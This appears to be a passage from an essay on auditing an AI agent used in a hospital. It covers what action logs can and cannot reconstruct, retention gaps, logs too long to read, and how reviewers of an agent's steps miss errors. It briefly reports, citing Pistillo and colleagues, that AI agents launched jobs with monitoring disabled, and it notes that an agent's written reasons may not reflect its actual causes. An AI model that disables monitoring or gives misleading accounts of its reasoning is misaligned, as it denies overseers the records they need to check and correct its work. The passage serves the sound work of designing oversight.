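| AI's part | S-2: the agent read 5,000 notes and analysed the trial | Prompts, model version and log |
| Reasoning | A-1: the statistician checked the analysis | Her notes |
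| Numbers | N-3 for the readmission rates, which an analyst recounted; N-1 for the appointment marks | Spreadsheet; sample of 150 notes |
| Explanation | T-2: the manager wrote the "because" section | Draft history |
| Action (added) | The manager authorised the calls; the nurse on duty can stop the agent | Signed order; result of the last stop drill |
| Review of removals | — | Nothing shows what the ward nurse read |

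The dash tells the auditor where to plant his errors.

### What a log can reconstruct

If the hospital has set up logging well, the agent's log contains the order and time of every action, the files the agent opened, the analyses it tried and the permissions it had. The auditor can use the log to establish whether approval came before action and whether the agent changed the list afterwards, but not whether the nurse understood what she approved or which options the agent never produced. The agent's written reasons may not be what caused its actions, and a rerun may give a different result, particularly if the supplier has changed the model.

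Logs can also have gaps. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched jobs with monitoring disabled. If the hospital kept its logs only for the six months the AI Act will usually require, an auditor who came after a year would find the first six months of logs missing.

A complete log may be too long to read. Pistillo and colleagues describe a mathematical project in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, generating 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). They estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish. Auditors of such work have to rely on other AI systems to select and summarise the material, and it is then unclear who checks the summaries.

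Even short logs are hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that showed the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing only the outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors either, so the auditor needs to check both the logs and the outputs. He could choose 20 removals at random, including some the nurse approved and some she rejected, and trace each one from the patient's notes to the call list.

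It helps if the hospital saves a copy of what the nurse saw on the approval screen. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, also asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. Both records are easy to collect at the time but almost impossible to recover later.

However, more documentation can make matters worse. The agent could fill in the one-page record in seconds, and the manager could sign it as carelessly as she might have signed the list. Tian and Narayanan similarly point out that a clear mathematical text does not show how well its authors understand the argument. The auditor should be suspicious if 40 removals carry the same sentence as a reason, if people completed their records after the action, or if nobody has ever entered a dash. Staff who expect managers to use the records against them will also write whatever is safest.

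The hospital can limit this by requiring the full page only for the original decision and for any change to the question, the method or the agent's powers, and one line for each removal. Five minutes of paperwork for each of the 38 or so removals a week would take the nurse more than three hours, which she could spend reading patients' notes. Once a month, a colleague could pick three removals from that week and ask her to explain them without looking at the record.
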